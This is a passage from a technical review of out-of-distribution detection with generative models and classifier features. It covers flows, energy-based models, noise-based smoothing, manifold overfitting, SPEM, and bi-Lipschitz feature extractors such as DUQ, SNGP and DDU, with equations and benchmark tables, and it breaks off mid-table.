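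In a harder test, the flow learned one class of a dataset and had to detect images from the other classes. Its average AUROC was 75.2% on MNIST and 76.1% on CIFAR-10. Two detectors based on other generative models reached about 97% on MNIST but only 66% on CIFAR-10. The familiar and unfamiliar images in this test come from the same dataset, so differences in how datasets were resized or compressed can't help the flow. Such differences may have contributed to its 97.0% in the earlier test, since gradients are very sensitive to fine detail.

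### Regularising by frequency

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that generative models rely too much on backgrounds, so they can assign a high likelihood to out-of-distribution images. Its method, *frequency regularisation*, extracts the high-frequency part of each image, where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel, and uses it to regularise training. This is meant to make the model rely more on the outlines of objects and less on smooth backgrounds.

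Frequency regularisation has nearly the opposite effect to a slope limit. In photographs, high-frequency variation is small, so a well-fitted density is steepest in those directions. A gradient penalty weakens their influence, while frequency regularisation strengthens it. High frequencies contain texture as well as outlines, and texture already dominates the likelihood in Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiments. Whether frequency regularisation makes a density more sensitive to content therefore depends on whether the model learns outlines or just more texture.

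### Penalising the slope of a classifier's score

A slope limit suits a classifier's anomaly score better than a density. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the classifier's energy as the anomaly score $S(x)$ and accept an input if $S(x)$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$. If $S$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ around an accepted input $x$, the detector also accepts every input in that neighbourhood within a distance of

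$$\frac{\gamma - S(x)}{L}.$$

The same argument applies to inputs the detector flags. Halving the slope doubles the guaranteed distance if the margin $\gamma - S(x)$ stays the same.

This score doesn't have to describe how common each image is, so it can separate normal data from outliers with a gentle slope. If two collections are 20 units apart, a slope of 1 nat per unit is enough to make their scores differ by 20 nats. By contrast, a normalised density at 3 bits per dimension needs a slope in the thousands just to fit the normal data.

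The GReg method trains on labelled normal images and an auxiliary collection of outliers. It penalises the gradient only at images that already have a suitable energy, because flattening the score around a misjudged image would spread the error to nearby images. The table shows what the penalty added to several ways of training a DenseNet classifier, measured by average AUROC over six outlier collections. POEM and clustering are methods of choosing which outliers to train on.

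| Normal data | Training method | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy loss | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy loss | 83.9% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | POEM | 79.8% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy loss with clustering | 93.2% | 93.4% |

These comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty well, and it improves results in every one, by 0.2 to 6.8 points. However, choosing outliers by clustering improves the energy-loss classifier on CIFAR-100 by 9.3 points, and adding the penalty then gives almost no further gain. More informative training outliers can apparently provide much of the same benefit as smoothness here.

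### Whether energy-based models are better detectors

Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tested whether the advantage of energy-based models over flows depends on how they are trained. They compared three training methods:

- contrastive divergence, the approach that Du and Mordatch used, which contrasts real images with samples from Langevin dynamics;
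- sliced score matching, which fits the slope of the log-density along random directions;
- VERA, which trains a second network to supply the samples.

They measured average precision, on which random guessing would score the proportion of normal inputs in the test set. On average, energy-based models trained with contrastive divergence scored 11.9% better than flows and those trained with VERA 4.3% better, while those trained with sliced score matching scored 4.3% worse. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, the flow scored 31.6%, contrastive divergence 60.7%, VERA 37.3% and sliced score matching 45.8%. The contrastive divergence score varied by about 25 points between training runs. On Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors, the flow scored 94.4% and the best energy-based model 72.8%. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein,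 2021), a longer study, also concludes that energy-based models without added labels or constraints have no inherent advantage on most datasets.

Class information helped much more, but the effect depended on how the model received it. Adding a classification loss, as in JEM, changed the results for real images on CIFAR-10 by anywhere from −10.8% to +7.3%, depending on the training method. Training the energy-based model on a classifier's features instead of pixels improved them by 49% to 54%. Without any labels, narrowing the network after each block, so that it had to compress what it passed on, improved them by 15% to 20%.

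Giving the classification loss more weight can also make the unnormalised density grow exponentially with distance from the training data, as Elflein and colleagues found. A slope limit would slow this growth but not stop it, because a log-density that keeps rising at even 1 nat per unit of distance eventually exceeds its value on any photograph. GMMC prevents such unlimited growth because its energy can't fall below zero.

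Even without a classification loss, energy-based models were unreliable on inputs outside the normal pixel range. When the test images had not been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Glow detected them perfectly, but the energy-based models trained on CIFAR-10 averaged only 58% to 69% and varied greatly between runs. The density can also be wrong closer to the data. When Wang and colleagues trained a model of Du and Mordatch's design on samples from a VAE, its ranking of outliers agreed only weakly with the VAE's. They suggest that with so few training images for so many dimensions, the network's inductive bias influences the density on outliers more than the data do. The model's lower likelihood for SVHN may therefore be an error that happens to help detection, rather than a sign of a more accurate density.

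The evidence indicates that most of the gains in energy-based models come from the training method, the class information and the architecture. JEM and GMMC outperform Du and Mordatch's model on SVHN without a slope penalty in their losses, and the three models in Elflein's comparison differ widely although only the training method changes. Spectral normalisation helped make some of this training stable, which is not the same as improving detection. Applied to a feature extractor, it helps the network keep different inputs apart. The gains from a gradient penalty are in Chali's flow, where it made the direction of the score predictable, and in Sharifi's classifiers, where it added up to 6.8 points. In both cases the penalty shaped the anomaly score directly, and neither result shows that a smoother density gives outliers a lower likelihood.

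## Adding noise to make the density smooth

A slope limit constrains the network, whereas added noise changes the data and leaves the network free to fit whatever density results. If each training image $y$ receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy images have the density

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(y)\,\mathcal{N}(x-y;\,0,\,\sigma^2 I)\,dy.$$

Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the data blurs their density, so the value at each point becomes a weighted average of the original densities around it. In a direction where the data have standard deviation $s$, the noisy data have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, so the narrowest directions widen the most. The previous section's Gaussian, with half its widths at 0.1 and half at 0.001, had a slope of about 39,000 nats per unit. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ reduces that to about 3,900, but it also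 worsens the average score from 3.4 to 5.1 bits per dimension because the noise is unpredictable.

Smoothing the density does not by itself make outliers rank lower. Suppose again that normal data are standard Gaussian in each dimension and the outliers have half the standard deviation. After training on data with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a perfect model assigns the outliers a higher log-likelihood by an average of $0.375/(1+\sigma^2)$ nats per dimension, whether or not the test inputs receive the same noise. Using the same noise level for every input can therefore shrink the gap but not reverse it. With $\sigma = 1$, which matches the standard deviation of the normal data, the gap is still 576 nats over 3,072 dimensions, and the AUROC is still practically zero.

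### Dequantisation and manifold overfitting

Dequantisation adds uniform noise to 8-bit pixel values so that a continuous density can be fitted to them, which blurs the data distribution on a very small scale. Without the noise, a model could raise the likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of density on the whole-number pixel values.

The same thing can happen on any set that has no volume, such as a curved surface inside the space of images. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the likelihood then no longer identifies the right distribution. Let the data lie on a smooth surface $M$ with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and choose *any* distribution $P^\dagger$ with a continuous, positive density along $M$. There is then a sequence of densities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ over the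 whole space such that

- the distributions they describe converge to $P^\dagger$;
- $p_t(x)$ goes to infinity at every point $x$ of $M$;
- $p_t(x)$ goes to zero at every point outside $M$ and its boundary.

The proof adds Gaussian noise to $P^\dagger$ and shrinks the noise's width to zero. Since $P^\dagger$ need not resemble the data distribution, the likelihood can grow without limit while the model learns the right surface but the wrong distribution along it, a failure called manifold overfitting.

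In the simplest example, the data take the value −1 with probability 30% and +1 with probability 70%. The model places a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ on each value. Up to a constant, its average log-likelihood is $-0.61 - \ln\sigma$ with the right weights and $-1.19 - \ln\sigma$ with weights of 80% on −1 and 20% on +1. The wrong weights lower the log-likelihood by 0.58 nats, but halving $\sigma$ raises it by 0.69, so a model with the wrong weights can score higher if its Gaussians are narrower. At any fixed width, the right weights still give the higher likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee the right distribution, but it doesn't show that training must miss that distribution. In practice training often does miss it, and a VAE trained on this example gave +1 a probability of only 53%.

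In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises training examples and assigns low likelihood to test data. Manifold overfitting can persist even with unlimited data, and it can't be detected from test likelihood, because test examples lie on the same surface as the training examples and get the same enormous densities.

The later survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues includes a theorem on unstable likelihoods. If a sequence of full-dimensional models converges to the *right* distribution, its densities must also grow without limit on or arbitrarily near the surface and come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else. The densities' Lipschitz constants, if they exist, must grow without limit too. A penalty that keeps the density stable therefore prevents the model from converging to the data distribution.

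In the first theorem, the density vanishes away from $M$, so a model that overfits in exactly this way would detect every outlier off $M$. Manifold overfitting alone therefore doesn't explain the likelihood inversion. According to the survey, however, the density can also diverge on a larger set that contains $M$. That set could include images of house numbers if a flow trained on photographs concentrates density around smooth images of every kind.

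### Why a little fixed noise is not enough

Adding Gaussian noise gives the data a proper density over the whole space, so the theorem's conditions no longer hold. The likelihood now has a finite maximum, which the right distribution reaches. But the distribution along the surface contributes little to the likelihood. If the two points above are placed in a space of 3,072 dimensions with noise of width 0.01, the wrong weights still lower the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats. Misjudging the width of the noise by 1.4% in every dimension lowers it by the same amount. A model can therefore improve its likelihood far more by refining the shape of a narrow peak than by correcting how much probability the peak holds.

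Experiments with fixed noise gave mixed results. The table shows the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features an image classifier computes for generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The figures for flows come from a second paper, *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022).

| Model | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, with noise | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, with noise |
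|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 184.0 | 185.9 | 257.8 | 257.8 |
| Energy-based model | 84.2 | 101.0 | 201.4 | 200.6 |
| Continuous autoregressive model | 98.7 | 34.7 | 162.6 | 136.1 |
| Flow | 137.2 | 103.2 | 222.7 | 222.9 |

The autoregressive model improved on both datasets, and the flow improved only on the simpler one. Some of these scores are doubtful, because Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that FID sometimes disagreed with how good the samples looked. Removing the mismatch in dimension had a much clearer effect. When they compressed CIFAR-10 images to 20 numbers with a VAE and then fitted a flow to those numbers, the FID improved from 270 to 175.

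A model trained on noisy images also generates noisy images. The second paper tries to undo this with Tweedie's formula, which gives the best estimate of the clean image in terms of squared error:

$$\hat{x} = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p(x_\sigma).$$

The correction moves a noisy sample $x_\sigma$ in the direction that increases its log-density, by a step that depends on the noise. It did not consistently improve results. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suspect that the noisy density is still so sharply peaked that the model never learned it properly, in which case the model's gradient would also be wrong.

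### Noise that shrinks during training

Wide noise gives a density that is easy to learn but far from the data, and narrow noise does the reverse. Tran, Michiardi and colleagues (2023), in *One-Line-of-Code Data Mollification Improves Optimization of Likelihood-based Generative Models*, use both in turn. At each training step they replace the image $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,x + \sigma\,\epsilon,$$

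where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. The second half uses the original data. At the start the target is a plain Gaussian, which any flow fits easily. Each later target is slightly sharper, and the model already fits the one before it. The aim is to reach a better solution than training on the sharp density from the beginning would find.

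Data mollification lowered Glow's FID from 74.6 to 64.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6 to 70.9 on CelebA. A VAE's FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 192.0 to 155.1. The noise schedule mattered for Glow, whose FID on CIFAR-10 was still 74.4 when the noise fell linearly. Tran and colleagues ran each image experiment only once, but nearly all their models improved. Mollification also raised the test log-likelihood of three kinds of flow on four small datasets of measurements. For one flow, it rose from −27.8 to −12.5 on the red wine data.

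Tran and colleagues found no particular benefit from a small constant amount of noise in their earlier trials. The evidence on gradually reducing the noise is mixed, because Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also tried it in their denoising models and saw no significant change. Their tuned noise was mostly around 0.01, whereas Tran's training starts from pure noise, which may explain the difference.

### Learning the slope at many noise levels

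Another approach is to keep all the noise levels and learn only the slope of each blurred density. This slope, $\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)$, is called the score. Denoising score matching trains a network $s_\theta$ to predict it from a noisy image $x_\sigma$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\,s_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma) - \frac{x_0 - x_\sigma}{\sigma^2}\right\|^2\right],$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image. The target points from the noisy image back to the clean one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and the average of their targets is exactly the slope of the blurred log-density. The network therefore never has to compute a density or a normalising constant.

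With a single small $\sigma$, the method has to learn the same sharply peaked target as a likelihood model. According to the survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, Song and Ermon addressed this by training one network on a series of noise levels. The high noise levels are easier to learn, and because all levels share the same weights, learning them helps with the low ones. To generate an image, the sampler starts at the highest noise level and moves down through the series. Diffusion models extend the series to a continuous range of noise levels.

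The survey cites proofs that diffusion models can recover a distribution on an unknown surface if the score is accurate enough, which likelihood training doesn't guarantee. But the density still becomes steep as the noise approaches zero. The sampler then has to move points onto the surface in a vanishingly short time, so the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, must grow without limit.

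### Better samples without better detection

These results mostly concern generated images, and a model can generate better images without becoming a better detector. Mollification ends by training on the original data, so it changes which solution the training finds but not the target density. By the entropy identity, even a perfect fit to that density can assign simpler outliers higher likelihoods than in-distribution data. Tran and colleagues report no detection test. Diffusion models generate far better images than flows, yet the one that Kamkari and colleagues tested still showed the likelihood inversion on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

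Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues tested detection after removing the mismatch in dimension. Their detector accepted images whose likelihood was above a single threshold, and they weighted the two datasets equally when computing accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, first compressing the images with an autoencoder raised accuracy from 36% to 95%. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy rose from 19% to 46%, and the best of their ten combinations of models reached 49%. Correcting the mismatch weakened the inversion on these colour images, but detection was still no better than guessing.

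### Adding noise only to the outliers

Noise has a much larger effect on detection when outliers receive more of it than normal data do. In the experiment by Kim and Yoon already described, noise added to SVHN alone raised Glow's AUROC from near zero to almost 100% once its width exceeded about 0.01. Their lower bound on the average lead of normal data combines the entropy identity with the entropy power inequality, which limits from below the entropy of the noisy outliers. The lead is at least

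$$\frac{D}{2}\ln\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the clean outliers and the second from the noise. For the scores from Nalisnick's Glow, including the entropy of the house-number images lowers the noise width that guarantees the right order from about 0.0104 to 0.0097 at best, so nearly all of the guarantee comes from the noise.

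This is an oracle experiment, because adding noise only to outliers requires knowing which images they are. Its value is in showing what the likelihood responds to. To turn the idea into a detector, Kim and Yoon estimate how foreign each image is and scale the noise accordingly. They call the method Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM):

1. Train a flow on the normal data.
2. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store its internal features $h(x_i)$. Clip unusually large values, which tend to make foreign images look familiar.
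3. For a test image $x$, find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between $h(x)$ and any stored $h(x_i)$.
4. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to $x$, with $\alpha = 0.4$.
5. Score the noisy image by its log-likelihood under the flow, and flag it if the likelihood is low.

Neither the flow nor the classifier needs further training. A second bound covers the case in which both collections receive noise, with random widths $\sigma_P$ for normal data and $\sigma_Q$ for outliers:

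$$\frac{D}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\; e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln \sigma_Q^2]}}{2\pi e\,\big(\prod_i (\nu_i + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_P^2])\big)^{1/D}}\right) - \mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

Here $P'$ is the distribution of noisy normal images and the $\nu_i$ are the variances of the clean normal images along their principal directions. More noise on outliers raises the numerator, and more noise on normal data raises the denominator. The bound assumes that the widths are independent of the images, although SPEM computes them from the images. It also does not control the last term, which may be large because the flow was not trained on noisy photographs.

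The noise is substantial. An image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise of width 0.04, or ten pixel levels. This noise has an entropy of 5.4 bits per value, compared with the 3.46 bits that Glow uses for an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. Only images with a similarity above 0.975 receive noise narrower than 0.01.

### Whether the flow or the similarity detects the outliers

Kim and Yoon tested ten pairs of datasets with a residual flow. They also tested a variant that drops the image and gives the flow only the noise, with $\alpha = 0.1$, and a detector that uses the similarity $\lambda$ without a flow. The table lists the AUROCs.

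| Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.56% | 99.15% | 99.42% | 99.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 2.77% | 93.59% | 94.60% | 95.30% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.63% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.46% | 98.30% | 98.76% | 98.94% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 87.97% | 92.06% | 94.40% | 94.45% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.67% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.98% |
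| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.50% | 99.93% | 99.89% | 99.90% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.88% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.19% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.86% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

SPEM improves on plain likelihood in every row, and it removes the inversion without failing on the reversed pairs. But the similarity alone does at least as well in nine of the ten rows. SPEM leads it only on SVHN against CIFAR-100, by 0.03 points, where plain likelihood already scores 99.5%.

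In the noise-only variant, the input depends on the image only through $\lambda$, so the flow's score can't contain any information about the image that $\lambda$ lacks. The spread of the 3,072 noise values gives the width of the noise to within about 1.3%. The flow converts this width back into a ranking, and almost any density model that penalises noise could do the same. When Kim and Yoon replaced the residual flow with Glow, the noise-only results changed by at most 1.2 points.

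Keeping the image can even make detection worse. With Glow, SPEM scored 86.6% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, while the noise-only variant scored 93.4%. Clean house numbers have a higher likelihood than photographs, and the noise has to overcome that difference before it can help. Kim and Yoon prove that discarding the image increases the average margin of normal data over outliers if the outliers have the higher likelihood and the noise is weak enough for the curvature of the log-density. With Nalisnick's gap of 2,290 nats and a log-density that curves like that of a Gaussian of width 0.01, both noise widths would have to stay below about 0.009. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the stronger noise that SPEM often adds.

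Kim and Yoon reply that they do not claim to surpass the similarity measure. They regard plain likelihood on the same flow as the proper comparison, and they take the noise-only result as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends more on an image's entropy than on what it shows. The oracle experiment supports this reading more directly, since it involves no similarity measure. Another of their tests shows that entropy is not the only factor. With pure noise as the outliers, a Glow trained on CelebA began to detect the noise at much lower widths than one trained on CIFAR-10, although Kim and Yoon consider the two datasets' entropies comparable.

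Kim and Yoon also argue that the flow can help when the similarity is imperfect. In a test with 15 kinds of corrupted MNIST digits as the outliers, SPEM beat the similarity alone by 0.9 points on changes in brightness and by less on fog and several other corruptions. It lost by 2.0 points on changes of scale and by less on rotated and shifted digits. They point out that the gains came mostly from corruptions that alter the entropy of the image. SPEM also matched or beat a nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet features on seven of ten dataset pairs. Its largest leads were on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the similarity alone did even better.

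Kim and Yoon's most direct test replaced the real similarities with random numbers, drawn around 0.65 for normal images and 0.60 for outliers. These numbers alone give an AUROC of about 76%. With SVHN as the normal data, SPEM reached 81.6% against CIFAR-10, 81.9% against CIFAR-100 and 78.5% against CelebA. The random numbers are independent of the images, so the improvement over 76% must come from the flow. However, the same kind of flow scores at least 99.5% on all three pairs by plain likelihood, so the noise made detection much worse. They report no such test for a pair with a likelihood inversion, where a contribution from the flow would matter most.

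## Densities over learned features and tabular data

In Kim and Yoon's experiments, an image classifier's internal features accounted for nearly all of the detection performance, and the flow over pixels added little. A more direct approach is to fit the density to the features instead of the pixels.

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features, and an output layer, which turns the features into label scores. ResNet-18, a common classifier, has 512 features before its output layer, whereas a small colour image can have 3,072 values. To build a detector, one passes the training images through $h$, fits a density $q$ to the resulting features, and flags any input for which $q(h(x))$ is low. Many images can share the same features, so the change-of-variables formula doesn't apply and $q(h(x))$ is not a density over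 images.

This reduces the influence of the fine texture that dominates a pixel likelihood, but it also discards information that isn't needed for classification. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are standard Gaussian, and the label is the sign of $x_1$ with occasional errors. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like (1, 0), although 1,000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. A detector should flag that value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement but ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, and it is impossible to tell from the labels which case applies.

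### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call it *feature collapse* when a network maps out-of-distribution inputs to the same features as normal data. If an outlier and a normal image have identical features, any detector that uses only those features gives them the same score, however good its density estimate is.

Li and colleagues demonstrated feature collapse clearly by training a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then testing it on dogs. Most dogs share the traits that separate cats from vehicles, and the learned features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class mean scaled by the features' covariance, had an AUROC of 53.7%. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats collapse as a challenge for detectors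 of this kind.

The smoothness constraints in this area apply to the feature extractor, unlike the slope limits on pixel densities. An upper limit on slope can't prevent collapse, because a function that maps every image to the same point has slope zero and satisfies any such limit. The extractor also needs a lower limit:

$$K_L\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \;\le\; \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\,\|x_1 - x_2\|, \qquad K_L > 0.$$

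The right-hand side limits how much the features change when the pixels change slightly, and the left-hand side guarantees that two different images have different features. A function that satisfies both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues built a classifier, DUQ, that has one reference point $e_c$ in feature space for each class $c$. A learned matrix $W_c$ maps the features to a vector of length $n$, and the score for the class is

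$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An input far from all the reference points counts as unfamiliar. Training moves each image towards its own class's point and away from the others, but it doesn't determine where unfamiliar images go. They therefore added the penalty

$$\lambda\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\|^2 - 1\Big)^2,$$

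which is zero only when the gradient has length 1. The one-sided version, $\lambda\max(0, \|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\|^2 - 1)$, punishes only steep slopes and costs a constant function nothing. On a two-dimensional test set of interlocking crescents, the network with the one-sided penalty was still confident far from the data. With the two-sided penalty, it was confident only near the crescents.

The two-sided penalty still doesn't impose the lower limit in the definition. For example, the function $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty, but it doesn't depend on $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, and they therefore call their explanation of its success speculative.

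With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary classifier with the same architecture had an AUROC of 90.6%, so about two thirds of the gain only recovered what DUQ had lost by changing the output layer. With FashionMNIST as the normal data and MNIST as the outliers, the best penalty weight raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, but the weight that worked on CIFAR-10 lowered it to 93.2%. The penalty also made each CIFAR-10 training epoch almost four times as long.

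### Spectral normalisation with residual connections

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from a worst-case argument. Nothing in the training data determines the labels of inputs from outside the training distribution, so the safest prediction there is a uniform one. The best overall prediction mixes the two cases:

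$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{in} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + P(\text{out} \mid x)\,\frac{1}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. To use this formula, a network has to judge how far an input is from its training data. An ordinary output layer doesn't measure that. Its confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes, and an image unlike anything in the training set can lie very far from the boundary.

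Their method, SNGP, replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the training examples in feature space. This works only if distances in feature space reflect distances between inputs. To preserve those, Liu and colleagues use spectral normalisation in a network with residual connections, where each layer computes $F(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1, it can cancel at most a share $c$ of the difference between two inputs, so

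$$(1-c)\,\|x - y\| \;\le\; \|F(x) - F(y)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x - y\|.$$

The lower limit comes from the residual connection, which passes $x$ through unchanged. Spectral normalisation caps only the largest singular value of a weight matrix. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and all others 0 satisfies the cap but collapses every direction except one. Valdenegro-Toro (November 2026) credits spectral normalisation with preventing collapse and omits the role of the residual connection.

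The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) gives the limits for $L$ layers as $(1-c)^L$ and $(1+c)^L$. With $c = 0.9$, the value in that paper's toy comparison, three layers can shrink a distance a thousandfold. The SNGP model for images has three groups of four residual layers, so at the same $c$ its twelve layers could shrink distances by a factor of $10^{12}$ without violating the limit. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that SNGP normalises only the convolutions and does not limit batch normalisation, which rescales the features. It also warns that reducing the number of features before the output layer makes collapse more likely.

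If there are fewer features than pixel values, no positive lower limit on the ratio of feature distance to image distance can hold for every pair of images. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, if a continuous map takes 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, every sphere around a photograph, whatever its radius, contains two opposite points with identical features. Liu and colleagues note that a network can approximately preserve distances despite a large reduction in dimension. This is possible along the low-dimensional set that natural images lie near, but an outlier may be far from that set.

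Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how alike two images are. Two random CIFAR-10 photographs are about 19 units apart, roughly the same distance as between a photograph and an image of a house number. An extractor that preserved every pixel distance exactly would leave the two collections as hard to separate by distance as before. Liu and colleagues expect the two limits together to favour distances that reflect meaning, but this effect has to come from training on labels, because the inequality contains only pixel distances.

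### A Gaussian for each class

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept SNGP's constraint and dropped its output layer. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features in each class and scores a new input by the density

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_c, \Sigma_c), \qquad z = h(x),$$

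where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. The classifier's label probabilities remain available for a separate purpose. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should have an uncertain label but familiar features, so a detector that looks only at label uncertainty would confuse it with an outlier.

The table gives AUROCs for networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10.

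| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, label uncertainty | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five ordinary classifiers, averaged | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU matches five separately trained networks with roughly a fifth of the computation. SNGP has the same constraint as DDU but does no better than the ordinary classifier on SVHN, so the constraint is not enough by itself, and the choice of score matters a great deal. It is harder to say how much the constraint adds to DDU, because DDU differs from the ordinary classifier in both the constraint and the score.

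Mukhoti and colleagues offer a second comparison as evidence of collapse. With handwritten digits as the normal data and FashionMNIST as the outliers, the feature densities of the two datasets overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older networks without residual connections, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. However, these networks differ in much more than spectral normalisation.

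### Whether the constraint causes the gains

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared feature extractors with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The bi-Lipschitz constraint could improve detection by reducing collapse, but not consistently across outlier datasets. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) relaxed the constraint and compared features with learned prototypes. It reported that this method avoided collapse and outperformed other single-network methods on images and text. If that result holds generally, the constraint is one way to keep features informative but is not necessary.

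Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that this family of methods detects outliers well but is poorly calibrated when the data shift gradually. A detector can rank inputs correctly, and so have a high AUROC, even though its confidence is a poor guide to how often the classifier is wrong.

Bui and Liu (2024) still use this constraint in *Density-Softmax*. They train the extractor with a two-sided gradient penalty, fit a normalising flow to the features, and multiply the label scores by the flow's density, rescaled between 0 and 1. When the density is near zero, all the scores are near zero, so every label gets about the same probability. The penalty pushes only the largest singular value of the extractor's Jacobian towards 1, so the other directions can still collapse.

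### Diffusion models on features without the constraint

Järve and colleagues took ResNet-18 classifiers, trained in the ordinary way, from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that also supplied the test sets. They fitted a diffusion model to the classifiers' 512 features and computed its likelihood with the probability-flow equation. They deliberately left out spectral normalisation, which many earlier studies of feature densities had used, because with it a good result could come from better features instead of a better density.

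With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC against SVHN was 93.3%, compared with 6.4% for the pixel diffusion model that Kamkari and colleagues tested on the same pair. The likelihood inversion therefore disappeared without any slope limit. On the harder pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one trained model scored 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 73.1% with the roles swapped. In the swapped case, the test images had visibly lower likelihoods than the training images, and Järve and colleagues suspect overfitting.

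OpenOOD divides outliers into near ones, which resemble the normal data, and far ones, which don't. The next table compares the diffusion density with other scores from the same classifiers.

| Normal data and outliers | Diffusion density | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours | Label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.3% | 69.2% | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.7% | 75.4% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
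| CIFAR-100, near | 76.2% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
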